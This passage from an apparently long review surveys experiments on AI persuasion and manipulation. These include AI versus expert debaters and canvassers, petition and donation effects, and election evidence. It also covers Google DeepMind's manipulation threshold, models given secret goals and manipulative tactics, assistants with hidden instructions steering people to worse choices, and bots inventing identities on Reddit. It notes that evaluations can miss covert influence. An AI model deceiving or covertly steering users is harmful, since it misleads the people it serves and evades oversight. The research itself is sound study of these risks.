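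The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one. It tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), so either side might have had a small advantage. Linch (2026) observes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the researchers had to help the humans and handicap the AI before the two tied.

The result suggests that AI's lead over the best humans depends on how much it can write and how quickly. Even the slowed AI was better than an ordinary persuader, since it tied with debaters who were about twice as persuasive as the average layperson, had spent about 16 paid hours preparing, and were arguing issues they had chosen.

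### Are facts the reason?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words work because they carry more facts. The normal AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Ratings from the people being persuaded fit this explanation. With the slowed AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people learned fell by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. The slowed AI also seemed more human.

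Across the human and AI groups in the first two studies, a line fitted to the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant.

Each additional claim adds less persuasive effect than the one before. At the 2025 experiment's estimate of 0.30 points per claim, dropping 25 claims would reduce the effect by 7.5 points, but the slowed AI lost only 4.2.

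These results do not prove that facts cause the lead. As in the 2025 experiment, the researchers did not randomise the number of claims. They changed the speed and length of the messages together, and longer messages also leave room for reasoning and for answers to several objections at once. The R² describes group averages, which fit the trend far more closely than individual conversations do. Among humans, it is based on only four groups, which also differed in talent, training and pay.

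The number of facts alone can't easily explain the debaters' results. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose better facts or they did something else well that counting claims does not measure.

An experiment on conspiracy theories comes closer to isolating the cause. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they found convincing, then had GPT-4 argue against it under different instructions. With the usual instructions, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

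So facts and reasoning matter a great deal, at least for false beliefs that evidence can contradict. It is less clear how much the number of facts matters. In another condition, Costello and colleagues told the model to be brief, which halved the number of words and cut the claims from 26 to 18 per conversation. Belief fell by 13.8 points, no less than without that instruction. At the rate implied by the contest with the debaters, a cut of that size should shrink the effect by about 1.5 points, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of less than about 6, so it can't settle whether a few well-chosen facts would persuade as well as many.

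Some AI models in the contests gave more accurate facts than the human groups did, and others gave far less accurate ones. Persuadees could barely detect inaccurate claims. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who considers it good news for human reasonableness that facts persuade, because people can then be talked only into what someone can reasonably claim about reality. That limit holds only if listeners, or somebody on their behalf, notice when a claim is false, so these results weaken his optimistic reading.

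### Five to ten months later

The researchers had not originally planned a follow-up survey, but in September 2026 they invited all the persuadees to answer the same questions again. By then, a median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two studies and five months since those in the third. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

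The 2025 experiment found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Here, about 15 per cent of AI's effect remained after a much longer period. The models and issues differ, but the results suggest that opinions keep drifting back after the first month. A single conversation in the winter would therefore do little for a campaign with an autumn election.

The 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up also suggest, as the one-month results did in 2025, that the people being persuaded were not just trying to please the researchers. But the follow-up cannot show how much of the original 12.9-point change was sincere, because a real change of opinion can fade too.

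The design of the contests gives a stronger reason to trust AI's lead. Human and AI persuaders argued for the same positions, and the people they tried to persuade answered the same questions afterwards, so a wish to please the researchers should have raised both scores about equally. It could explain the lead only if people were more eager to please after talking to an AI. Many may have guessed they were talking to one, since an instant 300-word reply is hard to mistake for a person's, but it is not obvious why that would make them more eager to please.

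AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect over time as the humans did, although the remaining effects are small for both.

### Typing to paid strangers

All the contests took place in text, which favors AI because it can write 300 words in a second. The website also slowed the human persuaders by preventing them from typing until their partner had replied and from pasting in prepared passages, which kept them from using AI-written text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have put people at a disadvantage compared with settings where they can reuse material.

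AI might lose much of its advantage in speech, because nobody can follow a voice that talks five times as fast as a person. Human persuaders might also gain from rapport and physical presence when they meet people face to face, as canvassers normally do. The researchers cite earlier studies as reasons not to expect too much from this. Those studies found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and that adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

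The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or a doctor may persuade in ways that a stranger does not, so the results do not show that AI would out-persuade someone the listener already trusts. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part, and some of them might do better than the debaters and fundraisers who did.

The persuadees had volunteered for paid conversations, and people who would never choose to have one may respond differently. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Linch goes further and estimates that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. This estimate is based more on AI's apparently modest influence in the world than on experiments,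 and it covers skills the contests did not test, such as building relationships and swaying mass audiences. It could be right even if AI is the better persuader in a short typed conversation.

A field experiment has since measured how much the paid conversation matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

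The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The gap arose partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. But even among people who heard the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

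The persuader in that experiment had to hide its purpose and wait for an opening, whereas a canvasser can knock on a door and start talking about the issue. People could decline to listen to a chatbot that argued openly, just as they can with a canvasser. The experiment also does not show what effect many full conversations would have, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research. The hidden arguments were brief asides, with a median of 54 words about basic income in each conversation where it came up, compared with 212 when the persuader argued openly.

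## Votes, petitions and donations: whether persuaded people act

Campaigns and charities want votes, signatures and money, but most persuasion experiments only measure opinion on a rating scale. A person can move from 45 to 55 on an issue without acting on it, while someone who has been at 90 for years may sign a petition the first time somebody asks. Recent experiments on elections, petitions and charitable giving suggest that effects on opinion are only a partial guide to effects on behaviour, so rating scales, though cheap to run, may not be enough for evaluators.

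### Candidates in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates, whereas the 2025 UK experiment dealt with policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

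In all three countries, people moved towards the candidate they had liked less. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved a candidate's opponents about 10 points towards that candidate. Americans may have been harder to shift because they had spent years forming a view of Donald Trump, but the experiments did not test that explanation. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, close to the share that lasted a month in the UK experiment.

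These effects are larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements. But the comparison is per person reached, and an advertisement takes much less time and effort from each person, since it lasts perhaps thirty seconds and requires no reply.

The models were told to be truthful and persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, but those that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". Two rival parties could give the same model the same instruction to be truthful and still spread different amounts of false information.

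A survey answer about which candidate someone prefers is closer to a vote than a rating of nuclear power is, but people who say how they intend to vote may still change their minds or not vote at all.

### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied petition signing, an act that researchers can observe. They recruited 14,779 UK adults through Prolific, some of whom took part in both of the paper's experiments, and gave each of them one of eight real petitions at a time. One petition, from the Electoral Reform Society, called for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Others opposed facial recognition or asked for an end to the suffering of mother pigs.

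A model, instructed not to reveal its purpose, then tried to persuade the participant to sign. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling or fluoride. Conversations averaged seven minutes. Afterwards everyone answered a survey question about whether they wanted to sign. Of those who agreed, the researchers counted only the people who then opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, accepted future emails from the organisation and clicked a button.

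The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026, from about 21 per cent to about 40 per cent. The second experiment used some newer models, but also different prompts and two different petitions, so the larger effect does not show that models had become more persuasive.

The first experiment also measured other kinds of behaviour. People who had talked to the persuading model gave the petition's sponsor about 8p more than the control group did, from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation when they could switch it to another charity. But in a dull task that earned the organisation 3p per click, up to 100 clicks, they made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. That difference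 was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. A short conversation may increase quick acts more than tedious ones, and none of the acts required much money or effort.

Neither experiment included a model that asked for a signature without arguing for it. Some of the effect might therefore come from the persuaded group being asked twice, once by the model and once in the survey.

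### Changing minds and getting signatures

The researchers next asked whether the techniques that changed opinion most also produced the most signatures. For each version of the conversation, they calculated its effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

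These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for opinion to predict.

The correlations compare techniques, not individuals, so participants whose support rose may still have been more likely to sign. On average, the conversations increased both support and signing. An effect on a rating scale is therefore some evidence that a conversation will also affect behaviour, but a poor guide to which conversation will affect it most.

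The more factual information people reported learning in a condition, the larger its effect on support for the petition, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But reported learning was only weakly correlated with the effect on signing, at −0.15 and −0.16.

Prompts that told the model to supply facts about the issue showed the same split. In the first experiment, these prompts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but both raised signing by almost the same amount, about 12 and 13 points. In the second, supplying facts was the most effective of the eight strategies at changing opinion and the least effective at getting signatures. The claim that information-dense conversations have *less* effect on action therefore depends on the second experiment. Even there, the fact-heavy approach had a large effect, raising signing by 16.2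 points.

Three strategies from the second experiment did best on signing:

- A "mega" prompt, which let the model combine all the other strategies, raised signing by 23.7 points.
- Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points.
- Leading people from a shared value to a stated intention and then to a pledge raised it by 20.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising supporters are different tasks. The effects on opinion came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing came mainly from those who did. For example, someone who already gives the protection of trees the highest possible rating can't rate it higher after reading more facts about forests, and may not need more facts to sign. A direct request and a plan for the next two minutes may be enough. The researchers checked whether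 this limit on ratings could explain the pattern by itself and concluded that it could not.

An evaluator who ranked models only by how much they shift opinions could therefore miss the model that is best at getting sympathisers to act. A party whose supporters often don't vote might find that model more useful than one that is better at changing opinions.

### Donating to Save the Children

The petition study had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which found AI better than experts at changing opinions, included human persuaders in a final study of charitable giving. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a model discussing something non-political. They then decided how much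 of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

The researchers told Claude to describe what individual donations achieve, which is different from giving general facts about an issue. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 per cent. The difference was 14.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 18.1), or roughly 15p per person. The 14.7-point figure comes from the November revision of the paper, while reports based on the earlier version give 10.8 points. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

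The revised paper describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than Claude's lead over the canvassers, because the ratio depends on a control group of only 341 people, and the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as low as 1.5 points or as high as 11.6. The lead comes from comparing Claude and the canvassers directly, without the control group.

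Linch objects that the paper overstates this result, since donating a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real donation decisions. Participants had also only just received the money, as a bonus. Someone deciding whether to set up a monthly payment from a bank account has more to lose and more time to reconsider. The study shows that AI can affect a choice involving real money, though the amount was very small.

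About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers, and the difference between the two was 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to 5.0). This fading may matter little to a charity, which keeps the money it has already collected, and a signature on a petition also lasts.

### The missing effect outside the laboratory

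Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no sign of similar effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing towards the side that paid for it, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

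This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation and a polling error of four points could hide a half-point swing in the opposite direction. Some of the campaigns using chatbots were also Democratic, so an unexpectedly good result for Democrats is not evidence against the chatbots those campaigns used. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one such campaign, run by Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters.

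Reply rates are more informative. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded to the chatbot. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, a group supporting Chris Taylor in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided and received over 10,000 responses, a rate of about 1 per cent. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which runs such chatbots, put the reply rate higher, at 5 to 10 per cent, and said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts.

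If the share of long exchanges was the same in Wisconsin, between 1,000 and 2,000 people had a conversation comparable to those in the experiments. Even if one in ten of them changed their vote, which is a generous assumption, Taylor would have gained only 100 to 200 votes from more than a million people texted. So a chatbot could be as persuasive as the laboratory results imply and still have no visible effect on an election.

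Simon, who considers attention the main bottleneck, also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 using traditional methods. Saving roughly a quarter to a half would interest campaigns, but it is modest for a technology that makes conversation almost free. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting people to listen.

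Trust is another possible obstacle. Tadepalli argues that participants in studies treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, which strangers online do not. The available evidence supports this argument less than the one about attention. The AI persuaded voters in the *Nature* experiments even though they knew it was trying to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

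People may be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They may have seen little point in arguing, since people in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade. The topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and voters might be warier of a political party's chatbot.

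Participants in experiments also hear only one side and answer questions straight away, whereas a voter may hear the other side's reply that evening, perhaps from the same model. Since chatbots in the *Nature* experiments moved voters in both directions, the effects of rival chatbots could partly cancel out. This would be less likely if one side had more money or better access to the strongest models.

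### Hidden use and repeated conversations

The visible record may be incomplete. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising and on voter data from Cambridge Analytica. Outsiders learned of this only later, and the most effective uses of AI in 2026 may also take time to become known. But a covert operation that changed millions of votes would probably leave some trace in the election results, even if nobody could identify the cause.

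Known covert operations have had little reach. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on them, in which none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread to real audiences. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists more recent reports, including some of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment, but acknowledges that such cases do not show how effective the influence is.

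Linch shares Tadepalli's doubts, but one of Linch's examples counts against them. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, although they also invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. In an OpenAI test, paid raters had put the quality of GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. The forum's users were not paid to read the arguments, but people post there to invite counterarguments, so it is an unusually easy place to find an audience.

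The field experiment by Velez and colleagues did not settle how repeated full conversations affect people, and this is still unknown. A dozen conversations over a campaign might have a lasting effect, or people might lose interest after the second.

### A field experiment that could settle the dispute

Campaigns that already text voters could test whether their texts affect turnout. They would choose at random whom to text, then use American voter records, which show who voted but not for whom, to compare turnout between people who were texted and people who were not. To measure the effect of the whole programme, they would have to include everyone they texted, even those who never replied.

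Such an experiment would need a very large sample. If 1 per cent of voters reply and the conversation raises turnout among them by 10 percentage points, turnout across the whole group rises by only 0.1 points. With turnout near 50 per cent, an experiment would need about 3.9 million voters in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If 5 per cent replied, it would need about 157,000 in each group.

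It would be much easier to assign people at random after they reply. Half would talk to a persuasive chatbot and half to one that discussed something unrelated to the election. Detecting a 3-point difference in turnout would then take about 4,400 people in each group, fewer than the Wisconsin campaign had available. Multiplying the effect by the reply rate would give a rough estimate of the programme's overall effect.

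Researchers could not tell from turnout records whether anyone had switched candidates. They would have to survey people after the election, or randomly assign whole voting districts and compare the official counts. Other groups could talk to human volunteers or have a new conversation every week, while the opposing campaign carried on as usual.

If the persuasive chatbot had almost no effect on people who replied, Tadepalli would be right that laboratory results do not carry over to politics. If it had a large effect but only 1 per cent of people replied, that would support Simon's view that the main limit is getting people's attention. If weekly conversations had a growing effect and people kept answering, that would seriously weaken the sceptics' case.

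## Tests of manipulation and deception on people

Researchers who test a model for manipulation also examine its tactics and whether its advice left people worse off, because opinion ratings and petition signatures do not show whether it persuaded people honestly. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, runs such tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

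Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its main safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in September 2025. Under the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially.

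The framework gives no number for this critical level. Before releasing a new frontier model, Google tests it and compares the results with an alert threshold, which should flag the model before it reaches the critical level. If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely, with outside experts if necessary. If a model has reached the critical level, staff must add safeguards and write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must approve the safety case before release. But if Google decides that a model over the alert threshold is still far from the critical level, it can move the threshold.

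Google concluded in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached the critical level. Later versions of a model need a new full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for their safety.

### Separating tactics from success

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe the experiments behind the Gemini 3 Pro result. The team ran nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each study covered one country and one of three domains:

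- In the policy studies, people considered a national policy. They could then sign a petition and give up part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group.
- In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then stake a £1 bonus on their choice and ask to see a financial adviser.
- In the health studies, people chose between two food supplements, one more effective and one with less risk of side effects. They could then trade their bonus for a trial supply and ask to see a health adviser.

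Everyone rated their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In both, the model had a secret goal, such as promoting the riskier fund. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it no instruction to manipulate and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. The results therefore compare the effect of a conversation with that of one-sided reading material, which is a stricter test than a comparison with people who read nothing.

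The team measured success by what participants believed and did afterwards. Among people who started out opposed to the model's goal, it counted how many crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among everyone else, it counted how many came to hold their view more strongly. The first count is crude, because it treats a move from 49 to 51 as a change of mind but not a move from 5 to 45.

The researchers counted tactics separately, using a second language model to check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They had checked the second model's judgments against 5,401 human annotations, but only for conversations about policy, so they counted tactics only in those conversations.

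When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used at least one of the tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies. When given only a secret goal, it did so in 8.8 per cent. Akbulut and colleagues call these rates the model's propensity to manipulate. The lower rate is more informative because nobody had asked for those tactics. But the model had still been told to win people over, so the rate does not show how often Gemini manipulates users who simply ask it a question.

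### More manipulation without more success

The table shows where the differences between the groups were statistically significant. "Both prompts" means the prompt to manipulate and the prompt with only a secret goal.

| Domain | Strengthened a belief | Reversed a belief | Agreed to sign or to see an adviser | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both prompts beat the cards | Both prompts beat the cards | Both prompts beat the cards | No clear difference |
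| Finance | Both beat the cards, and the prompt to manipulate did best | Both prompts beat the cards | No clear difference | Both prompts beat the cards |
| Health | The goal-only prompt did worse than the cards | The prompt to manipulate beat the goal-only prompt and the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The policy results are the most informative because the team measured both tactics and success there. Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but the researchers detected no difference in how many people changed their views, signed the petition or donated. With roughly 1,100 people per group in each domain, they could have missed a moderate difference. If half of those people initially opposed the model's goal, they could easily have missed a gap of about 5 percentage points in reversed beliefs.

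People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned others or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they examined. A model might also appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

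The number of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure both how often a model uses these tactics and how often it succeeds. They count failed tactics too because they regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself. People may have changed their minds because of Gemini's honest arguments, so the team calls its outcome "persuasive" efficacy, not manipulative efficacy. The gap in results between the two prompts comes closest to showing the effect of manipulation alone, and in most comparisons the team found no gap.

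Results differed by domain and country. Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health. This may be partly because the cards in the health studies, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive on health, and its safety training may also have limited it there. People in India were more likely to sign up or pay in the health and policy studies, although fewer of them came to hold their beliefs more strongly, so opinions and actions again did not change together. But the tests between countries compared how often people acted, not how much the conversations added to the effect of the cards. Some of the difference could come from a greater willingness to act regardless of what people had read.

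### Choices with a right answer

Experiments like Google's can detect influence more easily than harm, because someone who moves money from a steady fund to a riskier one may have made a good decision. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, solved this problem with a quiz that paid people for correct answers. During the quiz, a persuader argued for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding.

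Quiz-takers followed Claude more often than they followed the human persuaders, whether the advice was right or wrong. Claude's correct advice raised their accuracy and earnings, and its false advice lowered both. This is much clearer evidence of deception than a shift on an opinion scale, because anyone who accepted the false advice ended up with a false belief and less money. However, people have little attachment to a quiz answer and may give it up more readily than a view about their health or savings. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they were not experts like the debaters and canvassers who later competed against AI.

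Sabour, Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to everyday decisions in an experiment published in the journal PNAS in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants made three decisions each. Some were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best in the circumstances and three to be worse, such as a product that locked the buyer into a subscription or a response that amounted to blaming oneself.

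Participants rated options for financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting one of three AI assistants. One was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one had the same instruction plus a set of established influence tactics. The two assistants with hidden instructions shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

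Sabour and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), that the hidden aim alone could be as effective as the aim combined with the tactics. That agrees with Google's policy results. Apparently, a capable model with a goal finds its own ways to persuade people, and a list of tactics adds little.

### Influence that people did not notice

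Developers may not be able to find manipulative models through complaints and user ratings, because people often seem satisfied with an assistant that is working against them. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 87.2 per cent of people making emotional decisions called the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 86.5 per cent for an assistant with a hidden aim and 75.6 per cent for one that also had influence tactics. For financial decisions, the shares were 97.5, 86.8 and 78.9 per cent respectively. Each group had about 40 people, so a gap of 10 points could be chance. But most people in every group were satisfied, including those who had received bad advice.

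*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, reports a test of whether experts notice more. In it, 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to judge whether an advice scheme for a fictional farming cooperative was worth continuing. The work took about an hour, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

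*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four decisions about method that the analysts had to make and the two defensible options for each. For example, they could measure crops per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and assess all the member farms or only those enrolled in the scheme. Finally, they had to recommend expanding the scheme or ending it.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, and the analysts did not know this. The agent's hidden instructions told it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. In decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. An option's share therefore rose by 72 percentage points, from about 14 per cent when the agent opposed it to 86 per cent when the agent favoured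 it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin also report in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, their paper on the experiment, that the agent's preference made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of around 20 points, which the trial was too small to distinguish from zero. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the choice of method affects how successful the scheme appears. The researchers could correctly predict 82 per cent of the recommendations just from which methods the agent had favoured, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, and they registered their main plan only after 17 people had started.

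When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

It is hard to call this manipulation, because the agent made honest arguments for reasonable options, and an analyst with no strong preference loses little by accepting one. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The cooperative was also fictional, so the analysts had no client or reputation to protect, and they might have resisted a plainly worse option. Still, the experiment shows that a model can greatly influence experts without lying or exploiting anyone's weaknesses. A coin flip chose the model's preferences here, but if its developer or someone who had tampered with it chose them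 instead, a search for manipulative tactics would not reveal the influence.

### Consent, debriefing and low stakes

Akbulut and colleagues think causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups. A Google DeepMind ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

Researchers also cannot get full consent in advance, because people who know a model will try to manipulate them will be on their guard. The Google team told participants in the finance and health studies that they were trying out a new AI service. Afterwards, everyone had to watch a video and read an explanation of what had really happened, then pass a quiz on it.

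This debriefing protects people, but it also prevents these studies from showing how long the effects of manipulation last. Once people learn that a supplement does not exist, researchers can no longer measure their opinion of it. Researchers who study political persuasion, by contrast, can ask people about the same policy a month later.

The true danger could be larger or smaller than the measured effect, because some of the test conditions make manipulation harder than in ordinary life and others make it easier. Gemini had a single conversation, while a fraudster can spend months on one lonely person. But people may guard their savings more carefully than a £1 bonus. The Google team also did not let participants leave the browser window, to stop them from discovering that the campaign groups were fictitious, and this kept them from checking Gemini's claims.

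This research largely omits the settings that worry people most. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship, romance and the exploitation of vulnerable people as subjects for future work.

### Whether a score can decide a release

Google's critical level depends on severe harm in high-stakes situations, but its experiments measure how people respond when little is at stake. To estimate severe harm from these results, the company also has to estimate how many people a misused model would reach, how many would engage with it, and how much harm each bad decision would do them. An experiment on people can supply only one of the numbers in that calculation.

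Even this number is easy to misread. Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Suppose 2 per cent of people who read the cards invest in a bad fund, and 7 per cent of those who talk to the model do. The odds ratio is

(0.07 / 0.93) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 3.7.

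A rise from 40 to 71 per cent gives the same odds ratio but means 31 extra bad decisions per hundred people rather than 5. An alert threshold based on the odds ratio would treat the two cases alike. The ratio also depends on the cards, since more persuasive cards make the model look less dangerous. If safety training restrained Gemini on health, a low score there may reflect that training rather than a lack of ability.

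If Google gave every new model the same prompts and compared it with the same cards, a sharp rise in the score from one model to the next would be a good reason to delay release and investigate. A low score could not show that a model was safe with people in distress, or over months of conversation. The rate of manipulative tactics should have its own limit, because a developer could train a model to stop using them without much reducing its influence.

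Outsiders could check the alarm only if Google published the score that triggers it before testing the model. Otherwise they cannot tell how much the finding that a model has "not reached" the level depends on the data and how much on the company's judgement. Google could still sell a model that does reach the level. When it weighs the remaining risk, the framework allows it to consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

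## Nine automated persuasion tests run on fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models to check whether a score on one test measures how persuasive a model is in general, as readers often assume. The top models differed from test to test, which suggests that the nine tests don't all measure a single ability. The rankings differed partly because some of the strongest models refuse to manipulate.

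### How an automated test works

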